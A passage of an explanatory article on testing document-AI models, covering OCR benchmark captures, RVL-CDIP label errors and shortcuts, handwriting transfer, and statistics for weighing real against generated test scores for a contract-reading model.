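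| Model | Digital originals | Real5 average | Wild-OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 89.2 | 88.9 | 79.7 |
| dots.ocr | 88.4 | 86.4 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 87.0 | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 91.9 | 85.5 | 72.2 |
| MinerU2.5 | 90.7 | 85.6 | 70.9 |

Real5 and Wild-OmniDocBench are two sets of captures of the same original pages. Qwen lost less than half a point on one and 9.5 points on the other. DeepSeek-OCR was more than 11 points behind PaddleOCR-VL on Real5 but 2 points ahead on Wild-OmniDocBench. Most of the disagreement probably comes from how each team captured the pages. Suppliers who say their model works on photographs should also say who took the photographs and how.

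Scores fell more for tables than for ordinary text. Qwen's text score on Wild-OmniDocBench fell from 93.1 to 90.1, while its table score fell from 86.2 to 68.3. A model may therefore be more likely to misread a renewal date in a table at the back of a contract than one in a sentence, so the buyer should include both in her test.

Li and colleagues argue that models that first divide the page into regions are more fragile, because a mistake at that stage affects everything that follows. The three such models in their comparison lost 19 to 20 points, while models that transcribe the whole page at once lost 7 to 13. But the design alone is a poor reason to reject a model, because the difference was much smaller in PureDocBench, which tested many more models. On physical captures, its specialised models lost an average of 14.2 points if they divided the page first and 13.0 if they transcribed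 it whole.

### When developers train for the test's damage

Baidu's PaddlePaddle team made both Real5-OmniDocBench and the model that leads its results table. Four of the benchmark's seven authors also worked on PaddleOCR-VL-1.6. The makers of Wild-OmniDocBench also built DocHumming, which has the highest score, 87.0, in that benchmark's first results.

The scores may still be right. The Real5 images are public, and Alibaba's OvisOCR3 team, a competitor, also lists PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 at 93.2. But small leads may not be reliable. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives its own system 95.2 on Real5, while Xia and colleagues list it at 92.7. That 2.5-point difference would move the system from first place to third among the models they compare.

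A more serious problem is that makers who know which distortions a benchmark contains can train for them. PaddleOCR-VL scored 77.5 on Real5's photographs taken at an angle. Version 1.5, trained to cope better with distortion, scored 91.7. For version 1.6, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*PaddleOCR-VL-1.6*, 2026) applied 16 mild distortions, including blur, noise and small shifts, to their training pages. They then collected more pages like the ones where these distortions changed the model's output most.

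If a model was trained on pages with bends, tilts and glare, a test with the same kinds of damage is partly in-distribution, even if the model never saw the benchmark's own photographs. That is acceptable for a buyer whose files have the same damage, but the score is weaker evidence of how the model will handle kinds of damage that were in neither the training data nor the test. Zhang and colleagues found that even training with a combination of more than ten artificial distortions did not make the model stable on every page.

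Captures by an unrelated team are a better check, and the results are mixed. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 had steady scores on Real5, but on PureDocBench it lost 10.2 points between the clean and physical versions, close to the average for all 58 models. *TeleOCR* (2026) describes a model designed for both digital and camera-captured pages. It scored 88.5 on Wild-OmniDocBench, according to the Xiaomi report, but lost 18.1 points on PureDocBench.

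OvisOCR3, whose training data included photographed and artificially damaged pages, lost 7.8 points on PureDocBench, compared with 15.0 for OvisOCR2. It also improved on Real5 and on the photographs in a third benchmark, which covers 17 languages. The new version differed in many other ways, so the photographed pages may not explain all of the improvement. A model can also read better overall without reducing the loss. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) reports gains of about 8 points over an earlier model on clean, filtered and physical pages alike, so the loss from physical capture stayed at about 14.5 points.

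Simulated damage can also help with training, even if it makes a poor test. Li and colleagues trained DocHumming on about 3 million generated pages and applied artificial capture effects to about a fifth of them. It outscored a model trained on the same amount of data from a conventional generator by 3.8 points on the digital originals and 8.2 points on the physical photographs. DocHumming's training pages also had more varied layouts, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the capture effects.

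### The documents are still the same

A model that reads photographs nearly as well as digital originals may still do poorly on unfamiliar documents. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored 96.3 on the latest digital version of OmniDocBench and 93.2 across Real5's five capture conditions, but only 64.5 on PureDocBench's clean pages, which had not been photographed. Other models also score lower on PureDocBench than on OmniDocBench, and the two benchmarks may differ in difficulty and in how their makers recorded the answers. But Qwen3.8-Max dropped only from 93.7 to 83.3 between the same two tests, so PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 seems to have had particular trouble with the new material.

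The kind of document can also affect the ranking of models more than scanning does. *RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026) ranked 16 models by text accuracy on OmniDocBench's digital pages and on Real5's scans of them. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.80, which means that about 12 of the 120 pairs of models changed order. Between rankings on different types of page, such as newspapers and textbooks, the average tau was only 0.48, though chance explains some of this disagreement because each type had far fewer pages than the full set. Still, a supplier who has shown only that a model can read scans of familiar types of page has not shown that it can read the buyer's contracts, which may be the harder test.

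## Testing on documents from unfamiliar sources and layouts

The buyer's contracts come from a source the supplier has never used. The best evidence on how models handle unfamiliar sources comes from a simpler task, sorting pages into categories. Most developers of page-sorting models test them on RVL-CDIP, which has 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, including invoice, letter, memo and resume. The pages are real, but they all come from one archive of about seven million documents that tobacco companies released because of US lawsuits, so the standard test is in-distribution.

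Larson and Leach surveyed 34 papers that report results on RVL-CDIP. In 29 of them, the developers tested classification only on pages from the tobacco industry archive that RVL-CDIP is drawn from. The highest accuracy in the survey is 98.8%. This suggests that the task is nearly solved for English-language tobacco industry documents from before 2006, but it doesn't show how well models classify other documents.

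### The first outside test

Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, collected 1,002 pages that belong to the same categories but come from outside the archive. Most came from DocumentCloud, a public repository of government and legal documents, and the rest from web searches. The researchers kept only clear examples and found enough for 12 of the 16 categories. They estimated that about 65% of the DocumentCloud documents and 95% of those from web searches had never been on paper.

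DiT, which receives only the page image, scored 93.3% on the archive's test pages and 78.6% on the outside pages. The other five models lost more. VGG-16, for example, fell from 90.5% to 66.8%, and AlexNet from 88.5% to 56.7%. The losses varied greatly between categories. DiT recognised 97% of the outside emails but only 41% of the product specifications.

One possible explanation was that the models had learned to rely on the dirt and speckle of old scans. To test this, Larson and colleagues added simulated scanner noise to the outside pages. Most models' scores changed little, and DiT's fell further, to 70.6%. This result doesn't support the explanation, but the noise was artificial, so real scanning could still have an effect.

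These models are old, so the causes of the drops matter more to the buyer than the size of the drops. Larson and Leach separate several of these causes in an audit published in October 2026.

### Wrong labels, copies and stamped codes

RVL-CDIP has no official published definitions of its categories. Larson and Leach wrote definitions based on what each category contained, and seven students spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages against them. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Of all pages, 5.2% fitted no category, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted more than one. The error rate was 1.5% for resumes and 31.3% for letters, many of which were really memos. The total depends partly on these definitions, since another team might distinguish letters from memos differently.

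With that many wrong labels, a model can score 98.8% only by reproducing most of the mistakes, which it can learn to do because the training labels contain the same ones. For example, 54 test pages show only a notice that the image is not available online. Most such pages in the archive are labelled as advertisements, so all 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified all 54 as advertisements.

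A separate problem is that at least 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, and for specifications the share is 82.2%. The validation set has almost the same overall rate (35.4%), so the copies were spread throughout the collection before anyone split it, and a new random split would not remove them.

The third fault is that identification codes on the pages give models a shortcut to the right category. During the lawsuits, the parties stamped a code on almost every document, and 92% of pages in a sample had one. Documents with neighbouring codes tend to be of the same type, and about 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages begin with the digit 5. A program that received only information about the codes, such as their position and digits, put 69.2% of test pages in the right category, compared with about 6% for guessing.

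When Larson and Leach covered the codes with white boxes, the score of Donut, a published model that reads the page image, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. Models trained on the original labels used the codes mostly to reproduce labels that the page itself did not support. After training on corrected labels, no model lost more than 1.5 points when the codes were covered.

### What happened after the corrections

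Larson and Leach then tested 25 models, 13 of which they retrained under different conditions. They corrected the labels by moving mislabeled pages to the right category and removing pages that were ambiguous or fit no category. The table shows five of the retrained models. "Archive" is the score on RVL-CDIP's test pages, and "outside" is the score on the 1,002 pages from other sources, whose labels they did not change.

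| Model | What it receives | Original labels: archive / outside | Corrected labels: archive / outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image | 89.3% / 61.4% | 92.8% / 73.1% |
| DiT | Image | 92.8% / 71.2% | 95.9% / 86.9% |
| BERT | Text | 92.3% / 86.6% | 95.7% / 91.7% |
| LayoutLM | Text and its position | 93.4% / 91.0% | 96.7% / 96.7% |
| LayoutLMv3 | Text, its position and the image | 94.8% / 83.7% | 97.5% / 97.2% |

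LayoutLMv3 scored 11 points lower outside the archive when trained on the original labels, but the gap almost disappeared when it was trained on corrected ones. Faulty training labels therefore caused most of the apparent failure to generalise to new documents. Correcting them raised LayoutLMv3's archive score by less than 3 points, so the archive test showed little of how much they lowered its scores elsewhere.

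Almost all of the improvement came from one category, handwriting. The original LayoutLMv3 models recognised between 16% and 31% of the 176 handwritten outside pages, and the retrained ones recognised 93%. On the other 826 outside pages, the original models must already have been right about 96% or 97% of the time. Handwriting makes up 18% of the outside pages but only 6% of the archive's test pages. If it had made up 6% of both, the original models would have scored roughly 92% on the outside pages, and the drop would have looked about a quarter as large.

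The corrections also helped the seven image-only models, but these still scored 9 to 20 points lower outside the archive, so wrong labels explain only part of their loss. They had probably learned what pages in this archive look like, which helps little with a modern PDF, whereas an invoice contains many of the same words wherever it comes from.

DiT's score on outside pages can also depend heavily on how the model was trained. Larson and colleagues tested a published version in 2022, while Larson and Leach trained their own. The two versions scored almost the same on the archive (93.3% and 92.8%) but more than 7 points apart on the outside pages (78.6% and 71.2%).

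Faults in a test can make its scores too low as well as too high. Copies and codes had raised the scores on RVL-CDIP, while wrong labels had lowered them. With all three faults corrected, the 13 retrained models scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than before. The effects also overlap, so a reader cannot correct a published score by subtracting a few points for each fault.

### Zero-shot models as a control

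A lower score on outside pages could mean those pages are harder. To check this, Larson and Leach used zero-shot models, which could not have learned RVL-CDIP's mistakes, copies or codes. One was SigLIP 2, which matches an image to the best-fitting short description, here one of the 16 category names.

SigLIP 2 scored 54.0% on the archive's test pages and 93.1% on the outside pages. If the outside pages had been hard to classify, it should have done badly on them too. The lower scores of the image models trained on RVL-CDIP must therefore be due more to their training than to the difficulty of the new pages. A buyer who chose by archive score would have picked Donut (95.2%) over SigLIP 2, but Donut scored only 78.9% on the outside pages.

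Label errors explain little of SigLIP 2's low score on the archive, since correcting the test labels raised it only from 54.0% to 58.7%. The score was probably low because many of the category names describe their contents poorly. "Resume" includes some business cards, and "advertisement" includes scripts for radio commercials. A model trained on the archive could learn these conventions, but SigLIP 2 had only the names. The outside pages were clear examples of each category, so they suited a model working from names. They are probably easier than a typical office's files, so even LayoutLMv3's 97.2% may overstate how well it would do there.

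The same control works for the other faults. When Larson and Leach removed test pages that had a copy in the training set, the models trained on the archive's original labels lost 1.8 to 4.2 points, while the scores of zero-shot models that receive the image changed by −0.1 to +1.4 points. So the remaining pages were no harder, and the trained models had benefited from seeing the copies. Likewise, covering the codes slightly raised the scores of most zero-shot models but lowered the scores of every model trained on the pages with codes.

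The one exception was Jev, another zero-shot model, which scored 0.6 points lower without the codes when it received page images. The whole loss came from pictures of folder covers, where the code is often one of the few printed marks. Covering the code left these pages almost blank, which made them harder to classify. A control should therefore be checked by category as well as overall.

### Text recognition and category definitions

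RVL-CDIP contains only images, so developers whose models need text must choose a text-recognition (OCR) program, and the choice affects the score. Larson and Leach trained the same models on text from Tesseract, which is free, and from Textract, Amazon's commercial service.

| Model | Tesseract | Textract |
|---|---|---|
| Simple word-count classifier | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| BERT | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| LayoutLM | 89.4% | 93.5% |

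These differences of 4 to 8 points are much larger than LayoutLMv2's published improvement of 0.8 points over LayoutLM. The two programs agreed on 87% of the words in a typical letter but only 9% of those on a typical handwritten page. None of the 23 surveyed papers whose models needed such a program reported how accurately it had read RVL-CDIP.

A change of OCR software can look like a failure to generalise. LayoutLMv2's developers reported 95.3% accuracy on RVL-CDIP, using a Microsoft OCR service. In 2022, Larson and colleagues used Tesseract and got 88.7% on the same test pages and 55.6% on pages from outside the dataset. The outside score is almost 40 points below the published one, but nearly 7 of those points were lost on the RVL-CDIP test pages. Differences in training may have contributed to that 7-point loss along with the change of software, but the new documents cannot have.

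The contract buyer could run into the same problem if the supplier tested his model with an expensive recognition service and she installs it with a free one. She should either use the supplier's service or run both services on her own scans.

Sources can also define categories differently. Scanned cheques appear under both "budget" and "invoice" in RVL-CDIP, and Larson and Leach assigned them to "budget" because they were more common there. A test that put cheques under "invoice" would count a prediction of "budget" as a mistake. Larson and Leach point out similar disagreements in two other studies. Gu and colleagues (2023) used receipts as examples of documents that fit no category, and Sheikh and colleagues (2025) did the same with business cards. Both kinds of document belong to existing RVL-CDIP categories, so a model could be marked wrong for classifying them correctly.

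### Finding the cause of a drop

Suppose the supplier's model scores 97% on generated contracts but 80% on the buyer's. The buyer can test both sets with a general-purpose model that was not trained on the supplier's contracts. The table shows two invented outcomes.

| Model | Generated contracts | Buyer's contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's model | 97% | 80% |
| General model, first outcome | 92% | 91% |
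| General model, second outcome | 92% | 76% |

In the first outcome, her contracts are hardly any harder for the general model, and her answer key cannot contain many mistakes. The supplier's training is then the most likely cause of its model's drop, and she might do better with the general model. In the second outcome, both models lose about 16 points, which could be because her contracts are harder, the scans are poor, or her answer key follows a different rule from the supplier's.

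She can separate those possibilities by looking at contracts where both models give the same answer but the key has a different one. If the models' date is the last day of the term and the key has the first day of the next, the definitions differ. If the date is plainly on the page and the key is wrong, a lawyer made a mistake. She can also type out the text of a few badly scanned contracts and run the models on that. If the errors disappear, text recognition caused them.

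Both models should receive the same page images and the same written rule for choosing the date. Without the rule, the general model could do badly for the same reason SigLIP 2 did on the archive. If the two models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key should be checked, but it may still be right because two models can share a weakness.

### Pages that fit no category

A classifier with 16 categories will put every page into one of them, even a page of sheet music. Recognising that a page fits none of the categories is a different skill and has to be tested separately.

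The usual method relies on the model's confidence. For each category i, the model produces a raw score z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of category i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ sum of e^(z) over all categories

With three categories and raw scores of 3, 1 and 0, the highest probability is about 84%. If that is below a chosen threshold, the system sets the page aside. The system can instead use the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores. Raising all three raw scores by 2 leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy score from 3.2 to 5.2, so the energy score keeps information about the overall level of the raw scores that the probabilities lose.

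Larson and Leach tested this with 2,915 pages that fit none of the categories, including court filings, timelines and sheet music. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well a model's confidence separated these pages from pages that do fit. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen page that fits gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen page that does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

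They made the comparison twice, both times with the same set of pages that fit no category. The pages that did fit a category came first from the archive's test set and then from the 1,002 outside pages. The table shows the AUC for the highest softmax probability.

| Model | Fitting pages from the archive | Fitting pages from outside |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image) | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Donut (image) | 0.909 | 0.793 |
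| BERT (text) | 0.859 | 0.841 |
| SigLIP 2 (image, zero-shot) | 0.673 | 0.916 |

The first comparison made the image models look far better than they were. Their confidence was high on pages that looked like old tobacco-company scans and lower on modern ones. The archive pages all fitted a category and the modern pages did not, so a model could separate the two groups by appearance. Appearance no longer helped when both groups came from outside the archive. BERT, which never receives the image, did about equally well in both comparisons. SigLIP 2 did worse in the first comparison than in the second because its confidence was low on many of the archive pages.

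Larson and Leach also converted every image to greyscale first, because some of the pages that fit none of the categories were in colour and none of the archive pages were. Otherwise, colour alone would have been enough to tell the two groups apart.

None of the 13 trained models in this comparison was reliable enough to use. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of the outside pages that fit, the best model also accepted 59.5% of those that did not. If 100 of a firm's 1,000 files were not contracts, a system with those rates would accept about 60 of them as contracts and wrongly reject 45 of the 900 real ones.

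Correcting the training labels improved the separation for most models. Their confidence rose on outside pages that fit a category, but it also rose slightly on pages that fit none. The models had become better at classifying pages but had not learned to reject pages outside every category.

A supplier whose model recognizes contracts can easily make the first comparison by mistake. If he shows that the model accepts generated contracts and rejects real letters, the model may only be distinguishing generated pages from real ones. The buyer should test whether it can distinguish her own contracts from other documents in the same folders.

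### Unfamiliar layouts

The outside test pages for RVL-CDIP differed from the archive's pages in age, industry, layout and how the files were created, all at once. Some older extraction tests vary fewer factors. *VRDU*, for example, compares results on forms from one source when their templates appear in the training data and when they don't.

Wang and colleagues supply the recognised text with each form, so every model can work from the same transcription. They score answers by field type, so "4.0" can count as correct for the number "4", but "40 Main St." does not count for "4, Main St.". The fall of 13 to 27 points on an unseen registration form therefore cannot come from a different text-recognition program or scoring rule. The unseen form could still have been harder to read than the other two.

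He et al. trained five models on FUNSD, the set of 199 scanned forms, then tested them on altered copies of those forms and on 50 real forms from outside the set. The table gives F1 scores for three of the models.

| Model | Original FUNSD test | Altered text | Altered layout | 50 other real forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 | 90.3 | 86.8 | 85.0 | 57.9 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 89.9 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 62.4 |
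| BROS | 89.0 | 80.6 | 84.4 | 60.2 |

LayoutLMv3 lost about 5 points when the researchers merged or moved boxes of text, but 32 points on the real forms. It ranked first on the original test and the altered copies, but third of the five models on the real forms. The artificial changes therefore poorly predicted both how far scores would fall and which model would do best.

He and colleagues chose the 50 forms from RVL-CDIP because they looked different from FUNSD, so the drop is probably larger than it would be on typical forms. FUNSD also comes from RVL-CDIP, so these large losses show that a new layout can be hard for a model even when the documents come from the same archive.

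Some of the loss could also come from differences in labelling, because the team of He and colleagues annotated the new forms by hand and may have done so differently from FUNSD's annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that the boxes in FUNSD reveal where each answer begins and ends, so even a small difference in how people drew them could lower the score. Testing a model trained on a few of the new forms would have helped to show how much of the loss came from the layouts, but the benchmark doesn't include such a test.

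He and colleagues also tried two general training methods meant to improve performance on new data. On the 50 real forms, LayoutLMv3 scored 58.9 with one and 61.2 with the other, compared with 57.9 after ordinary training. Both scores were still far below the original score.

### Handwriting from other writers and centuries

Some of the buyer's older contracts may have handwritten amendments. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2024), in *On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models*, tested how well handwriting transcription models work on collections they weren't trained on. They trained eight kinds of model on each of seven datasets, in English, French, Spanish, German and Latin, and tested each trained model on the other six, for a total of 336 combinations.

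When models were trained and tested on the same dataset, their average character error rates ranged from 5.3% to 9.7%. On other datasets, the averages ranged from 37.4% to 53.9%, even though the researchers counted only the result from the best training set for each test. The averages exclude a few models that failed to learn their own dataset. Larger models did not transfer better than smaller ones.

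The researchers also trained the models on generated lines of text in about 4,000 fonts that imitate handwriting. The table shows the error rates of one model, CRNN, after three kinds of training.

| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the best other real dataset | Trained on generated lines in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM (modern English) | 6.4% | 34.9% | 11.9% |
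| Rimes (modern French) | 3.7% | 25.0% | 17.0% |
| George Washington (English, 1755) | 8.2% | 31.1% | 16.9% |
| Bentham (English, 18th–19th century) | 4.7% | 25.3% | 26.9% |
| Rodrigo (Spanish, 1545) | 1.7% | 40.9% | 22.2% |
| Saint Gall (Latin, 9th–12th century) | 7.2% | 33.6% | 21.4% |
| ICFHR 2016 (German, 15th–19th century) | 5.2% | 78.7% | 77.6% |

In six of the seven cases, training on generated lines gave better results than training on real handwriting from another collection, so real data are not always the best preparation for unfamiliar documents. Several of the real datasets come from a single writer and have far less variety than lines generated from thousands of fonts. But training on the target collection was always much better than either alternative.

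The first column of error rates also works as a control, but unlike a zero-shot model, the model here was trained on the target documents. CRNN transcribed the German manuscripts with an error rate of 5.2% after training on them, so they were legible. Models trained elsewhere must have failed because they lacked experience with that script, language or style of transcription. Training on text generated in modern fonts did not make up for this.

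Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza then looked for the causes of the errors. They measured how much two datasets differed in their text, by comparing how often short sequences occurred in each, and how much their images differed. The error rate was more strongly linked to differences in text. Its link to differences in appearance was weak and in the opposite direction to what one would expect, so this study provides little evidence about how much appearance matters.

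Finally, they tried to predict the error rate on a new dataset without its correct transcriptions, using information such as the model's error on its own dataset, its confidence and the differences in text and images. The predictions tended to rise with the real error rates but were off by 10.9 points on average. The buyer could use an estimate like that to learn that a model is likely to do poorly on her handwritten amendments, but if she needs 95% accuracy, she still has to label some of them.

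## Sizing the real test and deciding from both scores

The buyer now draws 200 of the firm's contracts at random from three groups: clean digital files, scans, and formats the firm has rarely seen. Her lawyers record the renewal dates, and she counts how often each kind of contract arrives. The table shows invented results for the supplier's model, with a 95% Wilson interval for each group.

| Kind of contract | Share of incoming contracts | Labelled | Correct | 95% interval |
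|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digital files | 60% | 100 | 95 (95%) | 89–98% |
| Scans | 30% | 60 | 51 (85%) | 74–92% |
| Unfamiliar formats | 10% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 55–82% |

### The weighted estimate

She again weights each group's accuracy, this time by its share of incoming contracts:

0.6 × 95% + 0.3 × 85% + 0.1 × 70% = 89.5%

The margin of error adds up the uncertainty from the three groups, using the square of each share:

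margin = 1.96 × √(sum of share² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number labelled) = 4.0 percentage points

The model's accuracy on her incoming contracts is therefore probably between 85.5% and 93.5%. Scans are half as common as clean files but contribute slightly more to this uncertainty, because she labelled fewer of them and the model's results on them vary more.

The model got 174 of 200 contracts right, an unweighted accuracy of 87%. That would be the right estimate for a firm whose contracts were 50% clean files, 30% scans and 20% unfamiliar formats. The buyer's sample has that mix only because she labelled extra contracts in unfamiliar formats.

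*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured a similar bias on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. When projects were chosen at random, regardless of size, and the same number of tasks was taken from each, the plain average was 3 to 4 points too low.

The generated score of 97% lies well outside the buyer's interval. The interval already allows for luck in which real contracts she drew, so luck is unlikely to explain the 7.5-point difference. Scans account for 3.6 points of it, unfamiliar formats for 2.7 and clean files for 1.2. The interval for clean files alone includes 97%, so the test has not shown a gap on those files.

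If the mix of incoming contracts changes, she can reweight the same results. If unfamiliar formats made up 30% of the contracts and clean files 40%, the estimate would be 84.5%.

### Small groups and perfect scores

For contracts in unfamiliar formats, the interval runs from 55% to 82%, so the model could be getting anywhere from 18% to 45% of them wrong. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 320 labelled contracts instead of 40.

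The interval would be even wider if the contracts came from only a few law firms. With eight contracts from each of five firms and a correlation of 0.3 within each firm, the margin would grow from 14 points to about 25. The buyer should therefore label contracts from as many firms as she can.

Qiu measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems made from templates. A language model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. It is also hard to estimate how much sources differ from a sample with few of them. With ten templates, the 95% intervals that Qiu calculated by resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. Estimating the correlation within templates from other data and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly worked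 much better. The buyer could likewise use an earlier model's results on her contracts to plan a test of a new model.

A perfect score on a small sample is easy to misread. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the usual formula then gives a margin of error of zero, as if the model could never fail. The rule of three gives a better answer. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication:

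highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ number of documents without an error

If the model had read all 60 scans correctly, its error rate could still be about 5%. A model that fails on 5% of scans gets 60 in a row right with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. To show that the error rate is below 1%, the buyer would need about 300 independent scans without an error. Both estimates use the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of error-free scans to get an approximate 95% upper limit on the error rate. The rule works for samples of more than 30.

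It also assumes that someone would have noticed an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a report of no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. If the lawyers check the renewal clause but not the amendments, they could miss errors, so 60 dates marked correct would be weak evidence that the model is accurate.

### Making scarce labels go further

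Suppose the firm has another 1,500 scans that nobody has labelled. A second language model could look at each scan and the date that the supplier's model returned, then give a verdict of right or wrong. This automatic checker will make mistakes, so its average verdict may be wrong too. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to measure such mistakes on the labelled documents and correct for them. If "right" counts as 1 and "wrong" as 0:

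estimated accuracy = average automatic verdict on unlabelled documents + average of (lawyers' verdict − automatic verdict) on labelled documents

Suppose the checker's verdicts on the 60 labelled scans compare with the lawyers' as follows.

| | Checker says right | Checker says wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawyers say right** | 50 | 1 |
| **Lawyers say wrong** | 3 | 6 |

The checker accepted 53 dates and the lawyers accepted 51, so the average correction is −2 ÷ 60, or −3.3 points. If the checker accepts 89% of the dates from the 1,500 unlabelled scans, the estimate is 89 − 3.3 = 85.7%. Its margin is:

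1.96 × √(variance of the corrections ÷ 60 + variance of the automatic verdicts ÷ 1,500) = 6.7 points

The 60 labels alone give a margin of 9.0 points. The new margin is smaller because corrections vary less than the lawyers' verdicts, since the correction is zero whenever the checker and the lawyers agree. Labelling 110 scans would have given about the same margin. But the margin for all her contracts falls only from 4.0 to 3.5 points, because the estimates for the other two groups have not changed.

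A later version, *PPI++* (2023), also decides how much weight to give the automatic verdicts. If they are useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the labels alone. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the gain:

effective number of labels = labels ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels ÷ all documents))

Here ρ is the correlation between the lawyers' verdicts and the checker's. In the example, ρ is 0.72, so ρ² is 0.52, and with the best weight the 60 labels are as informative as about 120 labels would be alone. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a checker whose ρ² is below 0.2.

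How often the checker and the lawyers agree is a poor substitute for the correlation. A checker that accepted every date would agree with the lawyers on 85% of these scans and add no information. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred. It agreed with them 68% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18. By Arawjo's formula, a correlation that low would raise the effective number of labels by at most about 3%.

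Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen labels for this method. Anyone adjusting the checker's instructions should use other contracts, because a checker tuned on the labelled ones will seem more accurate than it is. The buyer should choose which contracts to label before seeing any results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume that earlier results do not affect what people label next. Since the buyer's sample has three groups, she can apply the formula within each group or use a version for such samples, as in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024).

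### Why generated contracts cannot replace the unlabelled ones

*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) uses "synthetic data" in its subtitle to mean labels that an AI system assigns to real inputs, so the subtitle does not imply that generated documents would work just as well. In one experiment, Boyeau and colleagues estimated the accuracy of image classifiers on real photographs, using each classifier's own confidence as the automatic verdict. This increased the effective number of labels by about 50%.

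If the buyer put the supplier's 2,000 generated contracts into the formula instead of the 1,500 real scans, the average verdict would be 97%. The estimate would be 97 − 3.3 = 93.7%, far above the 85% that the lawyers found. The correction accounts for the checker's mistakes but not for the difference between generated contracts and real scans. Adding more generated contracts would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate too high.

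If she subtracts the whole 12-point difference between the generated score and the lawyers' result, she gets 97 − 12 = 85, the figure she already had. The generated score cancels out, so it doesn't make the estimate more precise.

Simply pooling the two tests is worse. The model got 1,940 generated contracts and 174 real ones right, or 96.1% of 2,200, and the large generated test almost completely hides the errors on real contracts. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that uses the real data to limit the influence of the generated data. Suppose the buyer wants to test whether the model is more than 85% accurate on her contracts, with at most a 5% chance of a false pass. The model passes if it passes that test on the real contracts alone. It also passes if it passes the test on the pooled data and passes a slightly looser test, such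 as one with a 7% chance of a false pass, on the real contracts alone. The chance of a false pass stays at or below 7%, however poor the generated contracts are. The generated data can therefore turn a near miss into a pass but cannot outweigh clearly bad results on real contracts.

A generated score can be more useful if the supplier has measured the gap between generated and real scores for other clients. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) estimates the gap for a new task from earlier tasks that have both generated and real data. For example, the supplier may have found that generated scores were 2 to 15 points higher than real scores for 19 earlier clients. If nothing distinguishes the buyer from those clients, there is a 90% chance that her gap is also in that range. Ignoring sampling error, a generated score of 97% would then predict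 a real score between 82% and 95% on her contracts.

That condition, which Tan and Zrnic call task exchangeability, is hard to meet. It fails if the earlier clients mostly had clean files and she has many scans, or if the supplier reports only the clients the model worked well for.

### Reading the two scores together

The buyer should decide what accuracy she needs before she sees the results. Suppose the firm requires 95% of the dates in its calendar to be right. A score is high if its whole interval is above 95% and low if the whole interval is below. If the interval includes 95%, the result is inconclusive and she needs more labels.

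| Generated score | Real score | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The generator covers what matters, or the real sample is easy or close to the training data | Find out who chose the real sample and where it came from, then look at the smallest groups |
| High | Low | The generator omits some kinds of contract or damage, the model uses a shortcut, or the answer rules differ | Find the groups with the most errors, read those contracts and run a general model on both tests |
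| Low | High | The generated test has a faulty answer key or too many rare cases, or the model trained on similar real contracts | Read the generated contracts it got wrong and count how often such cases arrive |
| Low | Low | The model cannot do the task, or both tests prepare the files badly or share a scoring fault | Check the input and scoring on a few easy contracts, then try another model |

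Two high scores are the best result, but they are weaker evidence if the supplier chose the real contracts. If only the real score is high, the generated test may be the problem, as it partly was for the models that Gan and colleagues trained on real clinic letters. The buyer could still use such a model, but she should check whether its failures on the generated test include rare clauses that would be costly to get wrong.

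Her result is in the second row. The model's score on generated documents is high, but the upper end of the interval for its score on real documents is 93.5%, so it cannot fill the calendar on its own. If both models do badly on the scans, she can print some clean contracts and photograph or scan them to see how much of the drop in score comes from capture.

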